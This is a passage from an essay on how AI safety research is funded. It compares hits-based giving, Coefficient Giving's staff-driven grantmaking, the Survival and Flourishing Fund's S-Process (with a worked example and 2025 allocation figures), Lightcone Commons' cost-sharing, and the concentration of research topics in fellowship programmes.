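Critics of hits-based giving object that it can excuse almost any grant. Karnofsky argues in his essay that a foundation looking for hits shouldn't insist on strong evidence, expert agreement or a full written justification. Those requirements screen out some brilliant ideas, but without them a foundation may end up funding whatever its staff and their friends find exciting.

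Results can't settle the matter quickly either. If a funder makes twenty grants that each have a 5% chance of success, there is a 36% chance that all twenty fail. If each grant has only a 1% chance, that rises to 82%. Twenty failures in a row are therefore only a little over twice as likely for the worse funder, which is weak evidence for several years of grantmaking. When grants do succeed, the accounts of that success usually come from the people who made them.

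The comparison with venture capital also fails on potential for harm, the criterion that Weinberg left out. An investor can't lose more than the money invested. A safety grant can speed up dangerous AI or discredit a good idea, so its losses aren't limited to the money spent. Hits-based giving is therefore quite compatible with a narrow veto. A funder can accept a low chance of success if it is strict about irreversible harm.

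### How Coefficient Giving decides

Few funders use any of these methods in a pure form. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call came closest to a published ranking, but the ranking was only the start of the process. According to Mendel, grantmakers spend much of their time eliciting better proposals by describing the research they want, suggesting projects to promising researchers and steering applicants towards bigger plans.

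The foundation's choice of staff therefore shapes its portfolio. Another grantmaker there commented that without Mendel, who knows interpretability and theory well, the foundation would have made fewer and worse grants in both areas. A specialist can judge proposals in their field faster and defend them to colleagues. The same grantmaker suspected that the foundation was neglecting other areas of similar size because nobody on the team knew them well enough. If so, an approach may go unfunded for years even though nobody has judged it unpromising.

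A critic in the same discussion thought this had happened to the hardest part of alignment. The critic argued that Coefficient could easily fund such work but mostly doesn't, because few of its grantmakers understand the problem as the most experienced researchers do. The critic added that those researchers are bad at explaining themselves to people who prefer experiments, and that most conversations go wrong because one side is asking for money. The critic guessed that one grantmaker who understood the problem as those researchers do could roughly double the amount of really well-directed money. Since many good candidates don't want to give up research, the critic suggested letting them distribute part of the foundation's money while keeping their jobs.

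Mendel reported that the technical safety team made $40 million in grants in 2024 and expected to exceed $140 million in 2025. The team had tripled in size, and he thought the additional money did about as much good per dollar as before. If he is right, there were probably more good projects than the foundation had staff to find. But nobody measures the impact of these grants, so this is an insider's impression, and he was trying to recruit more grantmakers at the time.

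In 2026 the foundation moved to larger and faster grants, such as the $160 million for Resolution. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* starts from "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns" and looks for founders to work on them, whereas a funder that issues a call for proposals can only choose among those it receives.

The $160 million would have paid for about 350 grants of the average size that UK AISI's Alignment Project could afford, and those grants would have covered more assumptions. One large organisation, though, can combine its results and takes up far less of the grantmakers' time. But a funder that decides in 12 days, as Coefficient did for Tsimerman's institute, has little time to find out whether others considered the same idea and had doubts.

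### Several judges and one purse

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, doesn't ask its judges to agree. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025) describes a round in which twelve "recommenders" each estimated how valuable the next dollar would be for every applicant, and how that value would fall as the applicant received more. Tallinn made similar estimates for the recommenders to decide how much money each should direct. A program then lets the recommenders take turns giving money to whatever they value most, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explained for an earlier round.

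Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, each have $200,000 to give in grants of $100,000. Ana values the first $100,000 to a theory group at 10 and the second at 6, and the first two grants to an evaluation group at 7 and 4. Ben values the evaluation grants at 9 and 5, and the theory grants at 1 or less. Ana goes first and funds theory, then Ben funds evaluations. Because the evaluation group now has its first grant, Ana values another at only 4, compared with 6 for more theory, so she funds theory again. Ben funds evaluations again. Ana has given the evaluation group nothing, although she thought well of it, and the $400,000 is divided just as she would have divided it if she had controlled it all.

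In the 2025 round, the recommenders sat in three groups. The Main Track had six, and the Fairness and Freedom Tracks, which emphasised helping the disempowered and avoiding concentrations of authority, had three each. An artificial "mean recommender" also gave out money according to the average of everyone's estimates. The results for five recipients, in thousands of dollars, were:

| Recipient | Main | Fairness | Freedom | Mean recommender | Total |
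|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 46 | 0 | 1,561 | 0 | 1,607 |
| SecureDNA | 1,423 | 0 | 77 | 0 | 1,500 |
| PIBBSS | 12 | 0 | 1,002 | 0 | 1,014 |
| FAR AI | 63 | 170 | 10 | 676 | 919 |
| METR | 192 | 15 | 265 | 76 | 548 |

One enthusiastic group was enough to get MIRI and PIBBSS more than a million dollars each. No track gave FAR AI, a safety research nonprofit, more than $170,000, but it was the mean recommender's favourite of the five, which suggests fairly wide support. A committee that voted on each grant would probably have preferred FAR AI to MIRI.

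The gaps between tracks exaggerate the disagreement for the same reason that Ana's record does. MIRI's gap is especially hard to interpret because two of the Main Track's recommenders, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, lead MIRI. If they stayed out of decisions about MIRI, a third of that track's recommenders had no say.

Letting one enthusiast fund a project is a good way to find unusual ideas, but it offers little protection from the unilateralist's curse. The fund has two partial safeguards. Tallinn can adjust the final amounts, and some of the money comes as matching pledges, which recipients get only if they also convince other donors to give. Most of MIRI's total, $1,392,000, was a matching pledge.

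Tallinn also moved money between worldviews during the round, so the announced budgets were a poor guide to the final portfolio. The fund had expected the Freedom and Fairness Tracks to direct $2 million to $4 million each, but the Freedom Track directed $13.99 million and the Fairness Track directed $1.8 million. The total was $34.33 million, compared with the planned $10 million to $20 million.

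A full round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund takes six to eight months, which is slow for a small organisation with salaries to pay. Trusted "speculators" can therefore approve smaller grants earlier. For its 2026 round, which was to distribute $20 million to $40 million, the fund said that most recipients get these grants within a month of approval. Over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had such a grant, so the early decision also filters applications for the full round. In 2025 the early grants exceeded the final recommendations by only $0.59 million in total.

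### Sharing the bill

When several funders like the same project, each would rather someone else paid for it. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* contrasts this with business, where early investors get more of the company for their money. In philanthropy the last donor does best, because others may already have covered the cost. If everyone waits, a project they all want can go unfunded.

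Habryka's organisation, which also helped develop the Survival and Flourishing Fund's software, built a platform called Lightcone Commons. Funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to what each is giving in that round. If one is giving $8 million and another $2 million, and both want a $500,000 project, they pay $400,000 and $100,000. Funders can make their own choices or follow an evaluator whose judgement they trust. They can see where their money would go before committing any, and leave if they don't like the result.

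Almost all evaluations on Lightcone Commons are open to every participating funder. This helps with the unilateralist's curse, since one evaluator's warning reaches everyone who might pay. The evaluators' fee is more doubtful, because they receive 2% of the money funders let them direct, so an evaluator trusted with $5 million earns $100,000. This rewards them for winning funders' confidence, whether or not they are right, and could make them reluctant to advise giving nothing. Lightcone Commons keeps records of past recommendations so that funders can judge the evaluators, but for safety research those records will take years to become informative.

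AI companies' shared fund takes the more conventional approach of choosing topics first and then inviting proposals. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients who shared a little over $5 million, chosen through calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content. Setting topics in advance makes proposals easier to compare, but it excludes ideas outside those four topics.

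### What beginners learn

Training programmes also shape the field's portfolio, and for longer than most grants do, because people tend to keep working on what they learned first. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 52% of the final presentations featured interpretability. Within two years, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up its original goal. Much of what those beginners learned is probably still useful, but a funder who supported MATS in order to diversify would have put a large share of the money into one approach.

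Pranjal Garg, who had been applying for AI safety fellowships, collected the projects advertised by four programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and labelled each with its research themes in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026). Garg calls a fellowship project "more like a bet than a menu", because a mentor has decided that the topic is worth several months of a new researcher's time.

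Counting projects by theme is an easy way for funders to notice that they have all been funding the same thing. The count would be more useful if each project were also labelled with what it assumes about future AI. A project on RLHF and one on weak-to-strong generalisation belong to different themes, but both will fail if people turn out to be unable to judge a more capable model's work.
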